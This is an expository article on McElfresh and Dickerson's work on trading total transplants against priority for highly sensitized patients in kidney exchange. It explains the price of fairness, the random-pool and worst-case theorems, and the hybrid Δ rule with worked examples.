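# McElfresh and Dickerson on balancing priority for hard-to-match patients against total transplants in kidney exchange

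## Kidney exchange and the cost of putting hard-to-match patients first

A kidney exchange is a programme in which patients with willing but incompatible living donors trade donors. For example, a woman who cannot give a kidney to her husband gives one to a stranger, and the stranger's brother gives one to the husband. The programme collects medical data on everyone who signs up, and at regular intervals an algorithm selects which of the possible trades should go ahead. Many programmes aim for as many transplants as possible. This tends to leave out patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys, so some programmes give these patients priority. Doing so can reduce the total number of transplants, because one hard-to-arrange transplant can use up a donor who would have made two or three easier ones possible.

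McElfresh and Dickerson (2018), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, asked how many transplants a programme can lose by putting hard-to-match patients first, and whether it can limit that loss. They found that the loss is small in a standard mathematical model of a very large pool, and that donors who enter without a paired patient do not raise its upper limit. In the smaller and sparser pools of real programmes, the loss can be severe, and two earlier rules for favouring hard-to-match patients set no useful limit on it. Their own rule limits the loss through one adjustable number, Δ, but in bad cases it does so at the expense of the patients it is meant to favour.

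### Cycles, chains and their limits

Researchers model an exchange as a directed graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by arrows (edges). Each vertex represents a patient-donor pair or a non-directed donor, who enters without a patient. An edge runs from one vertex to another if the donor at the first can give to the patient at the second. The weight of an edge is the utility of that transplant to its recipient. If all the weights are 1, total utility is the number of transplants.

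A cycle is a closed loop of swaps among pairs. *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil* (Bastos, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes one that surgeons in Juiz de Fora carried out in August 2024. A daughter with blood type A could not give to her father, who has type O. A husband could not give to his wife, and a woman could not give to her sister, because each patient's blood had reacted against the donor's cells in a laboratory test called a crossmatch. So the daughter gave to the wife, the husband gave to the sister who needed a kidney, and the other sister, who has type O, gave to the father. The hospital used six operating rooms at once.

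The need to operate simultaneously is the main reason why cycles stay short. Suppose that in Juiz de Fora the sister had given first, and that the husband had then backed out as soon as his wife had her kidney. The third patient would have had no transplant and no donor left to trade. Length also adds ways to fail. As Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, point out, a single illness or an unexpected crossmatch result can stop a whole cycle. Programmes therefore cap cycles at a small number of pairs, L, and in most of them L is 3. The US national pilot programme is a little looser about timing: under OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), each donor operation in a two-way or three-way swap must begin within 24 hours of the one before, once every hospital has agreed to proceed.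 (OPTN, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, sets US transplant policy.)

A chain starts with a non-directed donor, who gives a kidney to the patient in a pair. That patient's donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. The last donor either gives to someone on the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys or waits to start another chain in a later round. Each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one, so a donor who drops out does less harm. The patients further along lose their planned transplants, but they still have their donors and can try again. The cap on chains, R, can therefore be much larger than L, and some programmes have no cap. The OPTN rules allow up to 21 days between a patient's transplant and their donor's operation.

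A matching is a set of cycles and chains in which no donor or patient appears twice. The clearing problem is to find the matching M* with the highest total utility, where u(M) is the sum of the weights of the edges in M. Barkel and colleagues review how hard this is when the goal is to maximise the number of transplants. Fast exact methods exist if a programme allows only two-way swaps, or if it allows cycles and chains of any length. With a fixed cycle cap of three or more, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Most exact approaches use general-purpose integer programming software. A practical fairness rule has to work with such software, and McElfresh and Dickerson designed theirs to do so.

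### Sensitized patients

Some patients carry antibodies against other people's tissue types, often after a pregnancy, a transfusion or an earlier transplant. The usual measure is the calculated panel reactive antibody (CPRA) score, which runs from 0 to 100. OPTN (2024) defines it as the percentage of deceased donors expected to have at least one of the antigens that the patient's doctors have listed as unacceptable. Exchange researchers use the same score to estimate how many living donors a patient's antibodies rule out.

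A patient is highly sensitized if their CPRA reaches a certain threshold, which in practice is 80, according to Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014) in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*. The threshold is partly a convention. According to the 2026 review *Highly sensitized kidney transplant candidates*, no single definition is sufficient for every purpose, and an older one used a cut-off of 85% on a different laboratory test. The threshold also groups together very different patients. At a CPRA of 80, one donor in five remains possible on tissue type, compared with one in fifty at a CPRA of 98. A model with only two classes of patient cannot represent this tenfold difference.

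A patient with a high CPRA has few incoming edges in the graph. The patient's own donor may be as useful to other people as any donor in the pool, but the patient can join a cycle only if a donor in it can give to them. A CPRA of 95 rules out about 19 in 20 of the donors who have a suitable blood type. Sensitized patients lose out because they appear in fewer of the available cycles and chains, even though the standard objective doesn't penalize them directly, since a transplant's weight need not depend on how easy the patient is to match. When the only cycle that includes such a patient needs a donor who could instead take part in a larger cycle, the objective favors the larger cycle.

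These patients accumulate in exchange pools. Dickerson and colleagues found that roughly 60% of the pool was highly sensitized over the first 73 match runs of the exchange operated by UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, compared with about 17% of adults on the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys. Some of the gap must come from who joins, because patients with few antibodies can more often take a relative's kidney directly. The gap presumably also grows because easy-to-match pairs leave when they find a match, while the others stay for the next run.

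The same paper also reports that the median wait of highly sensitized patients was three times as long as that of less sensitized ones, a figure McElfresh and Dickerson repeated in 2018. It refers to the general waiting list and is now out of date. A new national system for allocating deceased donors' kidneys took effect in December 2014, and further changes followed in 2021. In *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Lentine, Smith and colleagues report that adult candidates with a CPRA from 80 to just under 98 received deceased donors' kidneys at a rate of 33.7 transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting, the highest of any CPRA group. The lowest rate, 18.6, was for candidates with a CPRA from 1 to just under 20. So for much of the highly sensitized group, the disadvantage on that list has disappeared or even reversed. An exchange can still provide a kidney from a living donor, which the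 list cannot, and those kidneys last longer on average.

Kidney exchange has grown. McElfresh and Dickerson put its share of US living-donor transplants at 10%, while Lentine and colleagues report that it accounted for 23.4% of the 6,419 performed in 2024, or about 1,500. The share is much higher for sensitized patients. *Temporal trends in kidney paired donation in the United States*, a 2024 study of national data, found that exchanges provided half of the living-donor transplants to patients with a CPRA of 80 or more in 2021. The National Kidney Registry (2025), a private exchange organisation, reports that its share of US living-donor transplants to patients with a CPRA above 80 rose from 29% in 2016 to 49% in 2024. It reports 50% for 2021, which would account for nearly all the exchange transplants in the national study, so the two counts probably use different definitions. Either way,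 sensitized patients who get a living donor's kidney depend heavily on exchange.

Hard-to-match patients are still a small minority of kidney exchange recipients. Lentine and colleagues report that among adults who received a kidney through paired donation in 2024, 7.1% had a CPRA from 80 to just under 98 and 2.2% had one of 98 or more, together about one recipient in eleven. This is far below the 60% in the UNOS pool, but the gap does not measure how much algorithms disfavour these patients, because the figures come from different years and different sets of programmes, and the UNOS figure describes people waiting rather than people transplanted.

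The UNOS exchange, which supplied the data for both the 2014 and the 2018 papers, is a small part of US kidney exchange. In *A Decennial Summary of the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program*, Gauntt and Toll (2022) count 366 transplants in its first ten years, during which an average of 249 candidates joined the pool each year. Since 2016, only about 10% of its matches have led to a transplant. The programme is still open, and HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, publishes a list of participating hospitals dated July 2025.

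### The price of fairness

The usual measure of the transplants lost by prioritizing hard-to-match patients is the price of fairness, which Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis set out in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had defined essentially the same quantity in *The Efficiency of Fair Division* (2009). Dickerson and colleagues applied it to kidney exchange.

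Let u be ordinary total utility and M* the matching that maximises it, the efficient matching. Let u_f be some other function that expresses a fairness rule, for instance one that gives a positive score only to matchings with as many highly sensitized patients as possible, and let M_f be the matching that maximises u_f. The price of fairness is then

PoF = (u(M*) − u(M_f)) / u(M*).

Both terms in the numerator use u, the ordinary measure of utility, even though the fair rule chooses the fair matching. If the efficient matching yields 10 transplants of equal weight and the fair one yields 9, the price is (10 − 9)/10, or 10%. The price is zero when the fair matching achieves as much total utility as the efficient one, and close to 1 when it loses nearly all of that utility.

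The price of fairness measures the share of transplants lost, but not how many more highly sensitized patients receive a kidney. Suppose that 2 of the 10 transplants in the efficient matching go to highly sensitized patients, and 4 of the 9 in the fair one. Two more sensitized patients then get a kidney, and three fewer of the others do (5 instead of 8). The price would still be 10% if the fair matching helped only one more sensitized patient. A programme judging a rule therefore also needs a measure of the benefit to the favoured group, which McElfresh and Dickerson report alongside the price in their tests.

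The number of transplants lost to a priority rule also depends on how strict the rule is. Dickerson and colleagues observe that requiring at least one highly sensitized patient in the match leaves the algorithm more options than requiring as many as possible. The loss also depends on the pool, so the same rule may lose no transplants in one match run and many in the next.

Existing practice shows why a ceiling might appeal to a programme. The US national pilot gives priority through points, and its algorithm selects the set of exchanges whose matches have the highest total. Until October 2019, a candidate with a CPRA of 80 or more brought a flat 125 extra points. The revised OPTN table has a sliding scale, from 125 points at a CPRA of 80 to 84 up to 2,000 at a CPRA of 100, on top of the 100 points that every match receives. Counting only those two items, a transplant is worth 2,100 points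 for a patient at 100 and 100 points for a patient below 20. In principle, the algorithm would give up 20 transplants for patients below 20 to gain one for a patient at 100. A cap on cycle length makes such an extreme trade unlikely in practice, and the table also awards points for other things, such as blood type. But the table does not specify how many transplants the programme is prepared to lose. Before the revision, McElfresh and Dickerson had already called priority points of this sort ad hoc.

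### The paper and its versions

McElfresh was in the mathematics department at the University of Maryland, and Dickerson was in computer science there. Dickerson was the first author of the 2014 paper while at Carnegie Mellon University. The UNOS exchange ran Carnegie Mellon's matching code.

McElfresh and Dickerson (2017) first posted the paper online in February 2017 and revised it that September. An earlier text has the worst-case results, the new rule and the test on real data, but not the theorem on non-directed donors in large random pools, which they added in revision. The conference version appeared in the proceedings of AAAI 2018, an artificial intelligence conference, and refers readers to the online version for appendices with the full proofs and further test results. The same proceedings contain a two-page student abstract with the same title, in which McElfresh and Dickerson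 (2018) add a short discussion of ethics and policy. They describe themselves there as market designers, who work out what a rule would do and leave policymakers to decide whether to use it.

The paper makes three contributions. The first is a theorem about the standard random model of a large exchange. The 2014 paper had bounded the price of fairness in this model for pools without non-directed donors. These donors create new ways to reach highly sensitized patients, so including them might have raised the price of fairness under a strict priority rule. McElfresh and Dickerson proved that non-directed donors do not raise the bound, and that with enough of them the price falls to zero. The second contribution is the hybrid rule, which favours highly sensitized patients under some conditions and otherwise prioritizes total utility. Δ sets the point at which it switches. The third is a test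 of this rule against two older ones on 314 real exchanges that UNOS recorded between 2010 and 2016.

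## What the proofs show: a low cost in large random pools, near-total loss in the worst case

The proofs that priority reduces total utility only slightly all concern a random model of a very large pool. Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, built the model to study hospitals that withhold their easy-to-match pairs. Dickerson and colleagues added two levels of sensitization and worked out the price of fairness, the share of total utility lost under a fair rule.

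### The random-pool model

Every patient and donor in the model has blood type O, A, B or AB. Type O patients can receive a kidney only from O donors, A patients from A and O donors, B patients from B and O donors, and AB patients from anyone. A pair's label gives the patient's type first, so an O-AB pair is a type O patient with a type AB donor. Even when the blood types are compatible, the patient's antibodies rule out a donor with a fixed probability, which is higher for highly sensitized patients and averages p̄ over the pool. Each edge is random and independent of the others, and the theorems describe what happens with near certainty as the number of pairs goes to infinity.

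It matters a great deal that the probabilities stay fixed as the pool grows, because a patient who can accept one in twenty donors of a suitable blood type then has 5 possible donors among 100 such donors and 500 among 10,000. So in a large enough pool, antibodies alone don't keep anyone from a match. The remaining obstacle is a shortage of certain blood types.

A type A patient with a type O donor joins an exchange only if the patient's antibodies rule out the donor, but a type O patient with a type A donor always needs an exchange. If p̄ is 0.4, there are four A-O pairs for every ten O-A pairs. Pairs that bring an O donor but don't need one are therefore scarce, and they have to be rationed in the efficient matching.

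Dickerson and colleagues assume that p̄ is below 2/5, that O is the most common blood type, followed by A, B and AB, and that O is less than one and a half times as common as A. They also assume that the highly sensitized share of the pool is no larger than p̄, and so below 40%. In the UNOS pool, that share was about 60%. With that many patients at a CPRA of 80 or more, p̄ would be at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the theorem does not cover such a pool. Dickerson and colleagues say similar results can be derived for a higher p̄, but they don't give them.

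### One transplant lost per patient

If a programme first matches as many highly sensitized patients as possible, and only then maximises the number of transplants, prioritising most of these patients doesn't reduce the total. For example, the efficient matching puts O-A pairs into two-way swaps with A-O pairs. There are more O-A pairs than A-O pairs, so some O-A pairs have to wait. But there are enough A-O pairs for every O-A pair with a highly sensitized patient, and picking those first leaves the number of swaps unchanged. The same argument works for O-B, A-AB and B-AB pairs.

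The exception is the O-AB pairs, in which the patient needs a type O donor and the type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. The obvious partner is an AB-O pair, and a swap between the two makes two transplants. The efficient matching instead places the AB-O pair in a three-way cycle with an O-A pair and an A-AB pair, which makes three transplants: the AB-O pair's donor gives to the O patient, the A donor gives to the A patient, and the AB donor gives to the AB patient. Serving a sensitized O-AB patient therefore takes kidneys from two less-sensitized patients, for a net loss of one transplant.

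To get the price, Dickerson and colleagues divide the largest possible number of such losses by the size of the efficient matching. If μ_X is the frequency of blood type X, then

PoF ≤ p̄ μ_O μ_AB / E,

where

E = p̄ (2μ_AB μ_B + 2μ_AB μ_A + 3μ_AB μ_O + 2μ_A μ_O + 2μ_B μ_O + μ_O² + μ_A² + μ_B² + μ_AB²) + 2μ_A μ_B.

Each term in E is the frequency of a type of pair multiplied by the number of transplants each such pair makes possible. The factor of 3 is for AB-O pairs, which go into three-way cycles.

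The bound is largest, at 2/33 or about 6%, when p̄ is 2/5, a third of people have type O, and the other three types have two ninths each. That mix is far from realistic for the United States, where about 44% of people have type O, 42% A, 10% B and only 4% AB. With those frequencies, the numerator is 0.0070 and E is 0.457, so the bound is about 1.5%. Dickerson and colleagues argue informally that the bound also holds for gentler rules.

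Their simulations agree with the theory on average. They generated 40 random pools at each of eight sizes from 10 to 500 pairs, using US medical data, and the average loss stayed between 0.2% and 1.5%. The spread was much wider in small pools. In a version based on UNOS data, pools of 50 pairs lost 2.0% on average with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, while pools of 500 lost 1.7% with a standard deviation of 0.8. A small pool can therefore lose far more than the average, even when it is drawn from the model in which fairness appears to sacrifice few transplants.

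### Adding non-directed donors

McElfresh and Dickerson extended the analysis to pools with non-directed donors. They assume that these donors have the same mix of blood types as the patients. They also cap chains at length 3, meaning one non-directed donor and two pairs, so the theorems don't cover the long chains that many programmes use. Adding non-directed donors does not raise the 2/33 bound on the price of fairness (Theorem 1), and the price is zero when β, the ratio of non-directed donors to pairs, is above 1/8 (Theorem 2).

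The proof builds the efficient matching step by step:

1. Two-way swaps cover all the highly sensitized patients outside the O-AB group, as before.
2. Non-directed donors with types A and B give to patients in A-AB and B-AB pairs.
3. AB-O pairs go into three-way cycles with O-A and A-AB pairs or, once the A-AB pairs run out, with O-B and B-AB pairs.
4. Type O non-directed donors start chains through the same kinds of pairs.
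5. Any type O donors still available, whether non-directed or from AB-O pairs, give to patients in O-AB pairs.

At each step some group runs out before the others, and β helps determine which. McElfresh and Dickerson calculate the price of fairness for four resulting cases. In two of them, no type O donor is left by step 5. Prioritizing the sensitized O-AB patients then loses as many transplants as it did without non-directed donors, but the efficient matching is larger, so the loss is a smaller share of it. In the other two, the A-AB and B-AB pairs run out earlier, and some O-AB patients receive kidneys even without a priority rule. The rule then has fewer of them left to help, so the price of fairness falls further.

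The price of fairness falls to zero when non-directed donors with types A and B can serve all the A-AB and B-AB pairs that remain after step 1. No three-way cycles can then form, so every AB-O pair can swap with an O-AB pair without reducing the total number of transplants. Proposition 1 in the paper's appendix shows that this happens when β exceeds (1 − p̄)μ_AB. If 4% of people have type AB and p̄ is at most 0.4, the required ratio is between 2.4% and 4%, much less than 1/8. The 1/8 figure allows for populations in which up to a quarter of people have type AB.

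Most exchanges fall short of even 2.4%, since the real ratio of non-directed donors to patient-donor pairs is often below 1%, according to the appendix. At such ratios, the price of fairness in the model is small but not zero. With US blood types, and with p̄ and the highly sensitized share both just under 0.4, the paper's formulas give a price of about 0.6% at one non-directed donor per 100 pairs, compared with 1.5% at none.

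The appendix states without proof that only four cases have a nonzero price of fairness, and calls the check tedious but straightforward. There appears to be at least one more. With the same US figures and one non-directed donor per 200 pairs, a few A-AB pairs remain after the AB-O pairs have gone into three-way cycles. Chains from type O non-directed donors use up these A-AB pairs and continue with B-AB pairs, and the donors run out before any O-AB patient gets a kidney. This sequence matches none of the four cases, and its price is about 1.5%.

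Theorem 1 still holds, because extra donors cannot make the efficient matching smaller, and prioritizing each sensitized O-AB patient still reduces the total by at most one transplant. The threshold in Theorem 2 is less secure. If the four blood types are almost equally common and antibodies rarely rule out a donor, the same sequence can occur at a β of 0.15, which is above 1/8. The loss of transplants there is well under 1%, and Proposition 1 doesn't depend on the list of cases, so the gap makes little practical difference.

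### Two adjustable rules and their worst cases

Dickerson and colleagues also proposed two rules that let a programme choose how much priority to give. Let u_H(M) be the utility that a matching M gives to highly sensitized patients, and u_L(M) the utility that it gives to the others. The α-lexicographic rule maximises

u_α(M) = u_L(M) + u_H(M) if u_H(M) ≥ α · max u_H(M′), and 0 otherwise,

where the maximum is over all possible matchings M′. If highly sensitized patients could get at most ten transplants, an α of 0.5 reserves five for them, and the rule then maximises the total. An α of 1 gives the strict priority of the theorems above. This is McElfresh and Dickerson's version. The basic version from 2014 measured α against all the highly sensitized patients in the pool, including those whom no matching could reach.

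The weighted rule multiplies the weight of every edge that ends at a highly sensitized patient by 1 + γ, then maximises the total weight. With a γ of 0.5, a transplant to such a patient counts as one and a half. This rule is easier to run than the α-lexicographic rule because it changes only the weights, so existing software can handle it. The α-lexicographic rule adds a condition on the matching as a whole, which interferes with the shortcuts that made the UNOS solver fast.

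McElfresh and Dickerson use small, artificial graphs to show how badly both rules can do. In the cycle example, L pairs without highly sensitized patients form a cycle. One more pair has a highly sensitized patient, who can take part only in a two-way swap with a pair from that cycle. The programme can carry out either the L-way cycle or the swap. The α-lexicographic rule picks the swap for any α above zero, because there is only one highly sensitized patient and any share above zero requires transplanting that patient. In the chain example, a non-directed donor replaces the shared pair and can either start a chain of R transplants or give to the highly sensitized patient, whose own donor then has no compatible recipient.

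| Rule and setting | Transplants in the efficient matching | Transplants under the rule | Price of fairness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-lexicographic, cycles up to L (Theorem 3) | L | 2 | (L − 2)/L | 1/3 at L = 3, 1/2 at L = 4 |
| α-lexicographic, chains up to R (Theorem 4) | R | 1 | (R − 1)/R | 2/3 at R = 3, 95% at R = 20 |
| Weighted, same graphs, large enough γ (Theorems 5 and 6) | L or R | 2 or 1 | as above | as above |
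| Weighted, no cap on chains or cycles (Theorems 7 and 8) | just under (1 + γ)N | about N | approaches γ/(γ + 1) | 1/2 at γ = 1, 80% at γ = 4 |

Higher caps normally allow more transplants, but here they also raise the possible loss. The results for α depend on the pool being so small. In a pool of 100 copies of the cycle graph, an α of 0.1 would require only ten of the swaps, and the share of transplants lost would be a tenth as large.

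The weighted rule gives the two-way swap a weight of 2 + γ and the cycle a weight of L, so it selects the swap once γ exceeds L − 2. Theorem 5 assumes γ is at least L − 1, which is more than its proof requires. With three-way cycles, the rule selects the swap if a highly sensitized patient has slightly more than twice the weight of any other patient.

Theorem 7 uses a non-directed donor who can start either of two chains. Suppose γ is 4, and one chain would serve 100 highly sensitized patients while the other would serve 499 patients who are easier to match. The weighted totals are 500 and 499, so the rule picks the shorter chain and gives up 399 transplants. As the chains get longer, the fraction of transplants lost approaches γ/(γ + 1).

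The fraction γ/(γ + 1) is also a ceiling on how much of the efficient matching's utility the weighted rule can lose, although McElfresh and Dickerson conclude that the rule offers no guarantees. After the adjustment, the matching that the rule picks must weigh at least as much as the efficient one. The adjustment multiplies a matching's utility by at most 1 + γ, so the chosen matching keeps at least 1/(1 + γ) of the efficient matching's utility. A γ of 0.25 would cap the loss at 20%, but it would give highly sensitized patients little priority, because the rule would give up one transplant only if at least four more of them got a kidney.

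The α-lexicographic rule can also lose more than the cycle example shows. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) studied lotteries that give every patient some chance of a match. They prove that when cycles can have up to L pairs, including any one patient reduces the total by at most (L − 1)² − 1 transplants, which is three when L = 3. In their worst example for L = 3, the patient's only cycle needs two other pairs, and each of those belongs to a separate three-way cycle. Including the patient leaves three transplants instead of six. If this were the only highly sensitized patient, the price of fairness under the α-lexicographic rule would be 1/2, not the 1/3 of Theorem 3.

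Under Chang and colleagues' limit, the percentage lost also depends on the size of the matching. Three lost transplants are half of a matching of six, but only 3% of a matching of 100. If a programme uses only short cycles, the percentage loss can be severe only if the match run is small or many highly sensitized patients each displace others. Long chains can lead to larger losses, since diverting one non-directed donor can mean R − 1 fewer transplants.

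### Why both results can be true

The random-pool theorems describe almost every large pool that a particular random process generates, while Theorems 3 to 8 each hold as long as one bad graph exists. Patients who lose their cycle or chain in the bad graphs have no other way to trade, whereas those in a dense random pool have many, and only the shortage of type O donors stops some of them from finding a new match.

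In one set of simulations, Dickerson and colleagues left out blood types and made edges to highly sensitized patients rarer as the pool grew, while other patients kept a constant chance of compatibility with each donor. Strict priority reduced total transplants by about 1% on average in pools of 10 pairs and had no effect on the total in pools of 25 or more. The simulations suggest that a shortage of donors for highly sensitized patients is not enough by itself to cause a large loss, and that the loss becomes large when the patients they displace also have few alternatives. This is more likely in the small or sparse exchanges where McElfresh and Dickerson say the loss is high.

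Ashlagi and Roth found the same contrast for a different constraint, which guarantees each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. Without this guarantee, a central algorithm might use only one of a hospital's pairs when the hospital could have arranged two transplants among its own pairs. The guarantee reduces total transplants only slightly in almost every large pool, although the worst-case reduction is very large.

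In *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, Zhang, Dai and Li (2025) require patients from different groups, such as races or sexes, to have similar average chances of a match if they have the same sensitization level. They prove that in a large random pool, a programme can favour one group over another among patients with the same sensitization level and the same patient and donor blood types while losing a negligible share of transplants. Any loss that remains must therefore come from differences in blood type between the groups. For a population that is 80% White and 20% African American, their bound on this loss is zero over nearly the whole range of p̄ that they allow. For one that is 90% White and 10% Asian American, it is below 1%.

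These figures are lower than 2/33 partly because the criterion does not favour highly sensitized patients over others, so it never requires a programme to break up three-way cycles for the sake of sensitized O-AB patients. The proof also relies on a dense graph, in which every possible edge has the same constant probability. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a technical simplification, and attribute the small losses in their own and earlier work to the many edges at each vertex of a large random graph. Pool size matters in their simulations. In pools of 100 pairs, with the same blood-type frequencies as in the example with a limit of zero, the stricter version of their constraint reduced total utility by about 6.3% and the looser version by 0.7%.

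## The hybrid rule: how it chooses, what it guarantees and where it falls short

McElfresh and Dickerson wanted a rule that, unlike the two older ones, would stop favouring sensitized patients once this took too much from other patients. They adapted one from *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, in which Hooker and Williams (2011) dealt mainly with health budgets.

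### Hooker and Williams's threshold

Hooker and Williams start with two people, whose utilities are u₁ and u₂. They take fairness to mean making the worse-off person as well off as possible, a principle they draw from the philosopher John Rawls. But if one patient is very hard to treat, a small improvement in that patient's health could use up resources that would do the other patient far more good. So they choose a threshold Δ and maximise

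- 2·min(u₁, u₂) + Δ if u₁ and u₂ differ by at most Δ,
- u₁ + u₂ otherwise.

The rule considers only the worse-off person's utility when the gap is small, and only the sum of both utilities when it is large. The factor of 2 and the added Δ make the two formulas agree at the boundary, where the better-off person has exactly Δ more than the other. Without them, a tiny change in one person's utility could make the score jump. Δ is in the same units as utility, so Hooker and Williams consider it easier to interpret than an abstract weight on fairness.

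They tried an extended version on an illustrative budget of £3 million for 33 groups of patients, and measured utility in quality-adjusted life years (years of life, with years in poor health counted for less). With a low Δ, the budget paid for every type of heart bypass operation but no kidney dialysis. Once Δ reached 5.6 years, it paid for 11 of the 12 dialysis groups but no longer covered most of the bypass operations. Dialysis provides fewer quality-adjusted life years per pound, but those patients do very badly without it. The average patient's expected total fell from 7.54 to 7.06 quality-adjusted life years.

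### A fixed order of priority

This function doesn't carry over directly to individual patients in a kidney exchange. Each patient either gets a transplant or doesn't, so the worst-off patient's utility is zero in every matching that leaves anyone out. Comparing groups avoids this problem but creates another, because the group with fewer transplants could be the easy-to-match patients.

McElfresh and Dickerson instead name the favoured group in advance. They compare matchings first by the utility of highly sensitized patients, u_H, and use the utility of the others, u_L, only to break ties. This ordering is called "lexicographic" because dictionaries order words the same way, by their first letter and then by their second.

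McElfresh and Dickerson first consider a strict version. If the gap between u_H and u_L is larger than Δ, a matching scores u_H + u_L. If the gap is at most Δ, the matching gets that score only if it gives sensitized patients the most they could possibly get, and otherwise scores zero. They reject this as too harsh, because it can select a matching that is worse for one group and no better for the other. Suppose Δ is 2.5 and the possible outcomes, written as (u_H, u_L), are (4, 5), (2, 5) and (5, 0). The first scores zero, because its gap is only 1 and sensitized patients could have had 5. The second scores 7 and wins, although it gives sensitized patients two fewer transplants than the first and everyone else the same number.

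The final version replaces the zero with a score that rises with u_H:

| Gap between the groups | Score u_Δ |
|---|---|
| u_L exceeds u_H by more than Δ | u_H + u_L − Δ |
| The two differ by at most Δ | 2u_H |
| u_H exceeds u_L by more than Δ | u_H + u_L + Δ |

McElfresh and Dickerson call the middle row the fair region and the other two the utilitarian region. One formula covers all three rows. It adds u_H − u_L to total utility, but never adds or subtracts more than Δ. In the middle row, this gives (u_H + u_L) + (u_H − u_L) = 2u_H. A matching therefore gets a bonus if sensitized patients receive more utility than the others and a penalty if they receive less.

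The rule selects the matching with the highest score. In the fair region, u_L does not affect the score, so (4, 5) and (4, 2) both score 8 when Δ is 2.5. Algorithm 1 in the paper breaks such ties. It starts with any top-scoring matching and keeps it if it lies in the utilitarian region. If it lies in the fair region, the algorithm chooses the matching with the highest u_L among the top-scoring matchings with the same u_H, here (4, 5).

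The score is linear within each row of the table, although it is not a simple sum of edge weights. A programme could therefore use existing software to solve one integer program for each row, with the condition on the gap as an extra constraint, and keep the best of the three results. Like the constraint in the α-lexicographic rule, this one applies to the matching as a whole.

### A worked example

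Suppose a match run has three possible matchings. A gives 2 transplants to highly sensitized patients and 8 to others, B gives 4 and 5, and C gives 5 and 0.

| Matching | (u_H, u_L) | Total | Score at Δ = 1 | Score at Δ = 2.5 | Score at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 8) | 10 | **9** | 7.5 | 6 |
| B | (4, 5) | 9 | 8 | **8** | 8 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | **9** |

The rule selects A when Δ is below 2, B when it is between 2 and 3, and C when it is above 3. The older rules can also select the fairer matchings, B and C. At α = 0.5, the α-lexicographic rule requires at least 2.5 of the 5 transplants that sensitized patients could get, and it selects B. At α = 1, it selects C. The weighted rule selects B at γ = 1, with a weighted total of 13 against 12 for A and 10 for C. At γ = 5, it selects C, with 30 against 29 for B.

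Hooker and Williams's function, applied to the same group totals, doesn't select C at any Δ, because C leaves one group with nothing. Under McElfresh and Dickerson's function, it doesn't matter how little the other group gets as long as the bonus is large enough.

The choice of C at Δ = 4 does not fit the paper's summary, in which the rule favours disadvantaged groups until too much efficiency is lost and then "switches to a utilitarian objective". C's gap of 5 puts it in the utilitarian region, yet it has the lowest total of the three matchings. It wins because it gets a bonus of 4, while A, also in the utilitarian region, gets a penalty of 4. The rule chooses by total only between matchings on the same side of the fair region.

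With two groups, apart from ties, raising Δ never leads to a matching with fewer transplants for sensitized patients or more transplants in total. Its effect was less consistent in Hooker and Williams's health budget, where the average rose again, to 7.19 years, at the highest values of Δ.

### The limit on lost utility

The rule's guarantee follows directly from the cap on the bonus and the penalty. Let E be the efficient matching, with total utility u_E, and let F be the matching the rule selects.

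1. F's score is at most u(F) + Δ, because the bonus is at most Δ.
2. E's score is at least u_E − Δ, because the penalty is at most Δ.
3. F's score is at least as high as E's, so u(F) + Δ ≥ u_E − Δ.
4. The loss u_E − u(F) is therefore at most 2Δ, and the price of fairness is at most 2Δ/u_E.

In the example, choosing B reduces the total by 10% when Δ is 2.5, and the limit on the loss is 50%. Choosing C reduces it by 50% when Δ is 4, and the limit is 80%. No lower limit would hold in every case, because if A and C were the only options, the rule would switch to C as soon as Δ passed 2.5, when the loss is 50% and the limit is just above 50%.

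McElfresh and Dickerson recommend the hybrid rule for small or sparse exchanges because of this guarantee. However, the guaranteed limit is often much looser than the actual loss. Suppose a programme will accept losing up to 10% of its transplants. To guarantee this in the example, it must set Δ at 0.5, and the rule then selects A. B would also meet the programme's limit, since it loses exactly 10%, and it gives two more transplants to sensitized patients. But the rule selects B only when Δ is at least 2, and the guarantee then allows a loss of up to 40%.

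A programme could apply its limit more directly by first finding the efficient matching, then giving sensitized patients as many transplants as possible while keeping the total at or above 90% of the efficient matching's total. In the example, this selects B.

### The gap is not the loss

The hybrid rule can miss such opportunities because its trigger is the gap between the two groups' totals, and a large gap does not mean that helping more sensitized patients would greatly reduce the number of transplants. For example, an efficient matching might give transplants to 5 sensitized patients and 25 others, while an alternative gives them to 7 and 23, for the same total. With Δ at 2, both score 28, and Algorithm 1 may return either. If the alternative included only 22 others, the rule would reject it for losing one transplant in 30, or about 3%, although the guarantee allows a loss of 13%.

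The problem is worse when sensitized patients are a small minority of recipients, as they are in US kidney exchange overall. For example, an efficient matching of (2, 20) has about the US proportion, and an alternative of (4, 17) loses one transplant in 22. The rule ranks the alternative higher only if Δ is above 14. The limit on the loss is then more than 127%, which has no effect because a loss can't exceed 100%.

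More generally, if Δ is low enough to keep the guaranteed limit on lost utility below 100%, the rule will give up utility only for a matching in which sensitized patients get more than a quarter of the efficient total. A matching with the full penalty can't beat the efficient matching unless its total is at least as high. Any other matching scores at most 2u_H and must score at least u_E − Δ to be chosen. The limit is below 100% only if Δ is less than half of u_E, so 2u_H must be more than half of u_E. This condition should be easier to meet in the UNOS exchange, where most of the pool was highly sensitized.

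Group totals also depend on group size. Hooker and Williams account for this by comparing the average utility per member. If a pool has 10 highly sensitized patients and 90 others, and everyone gets a transplant, the averages are equal but the totals differ by 80, which McElfresh and Dickerson's function treats as a very large inequality.

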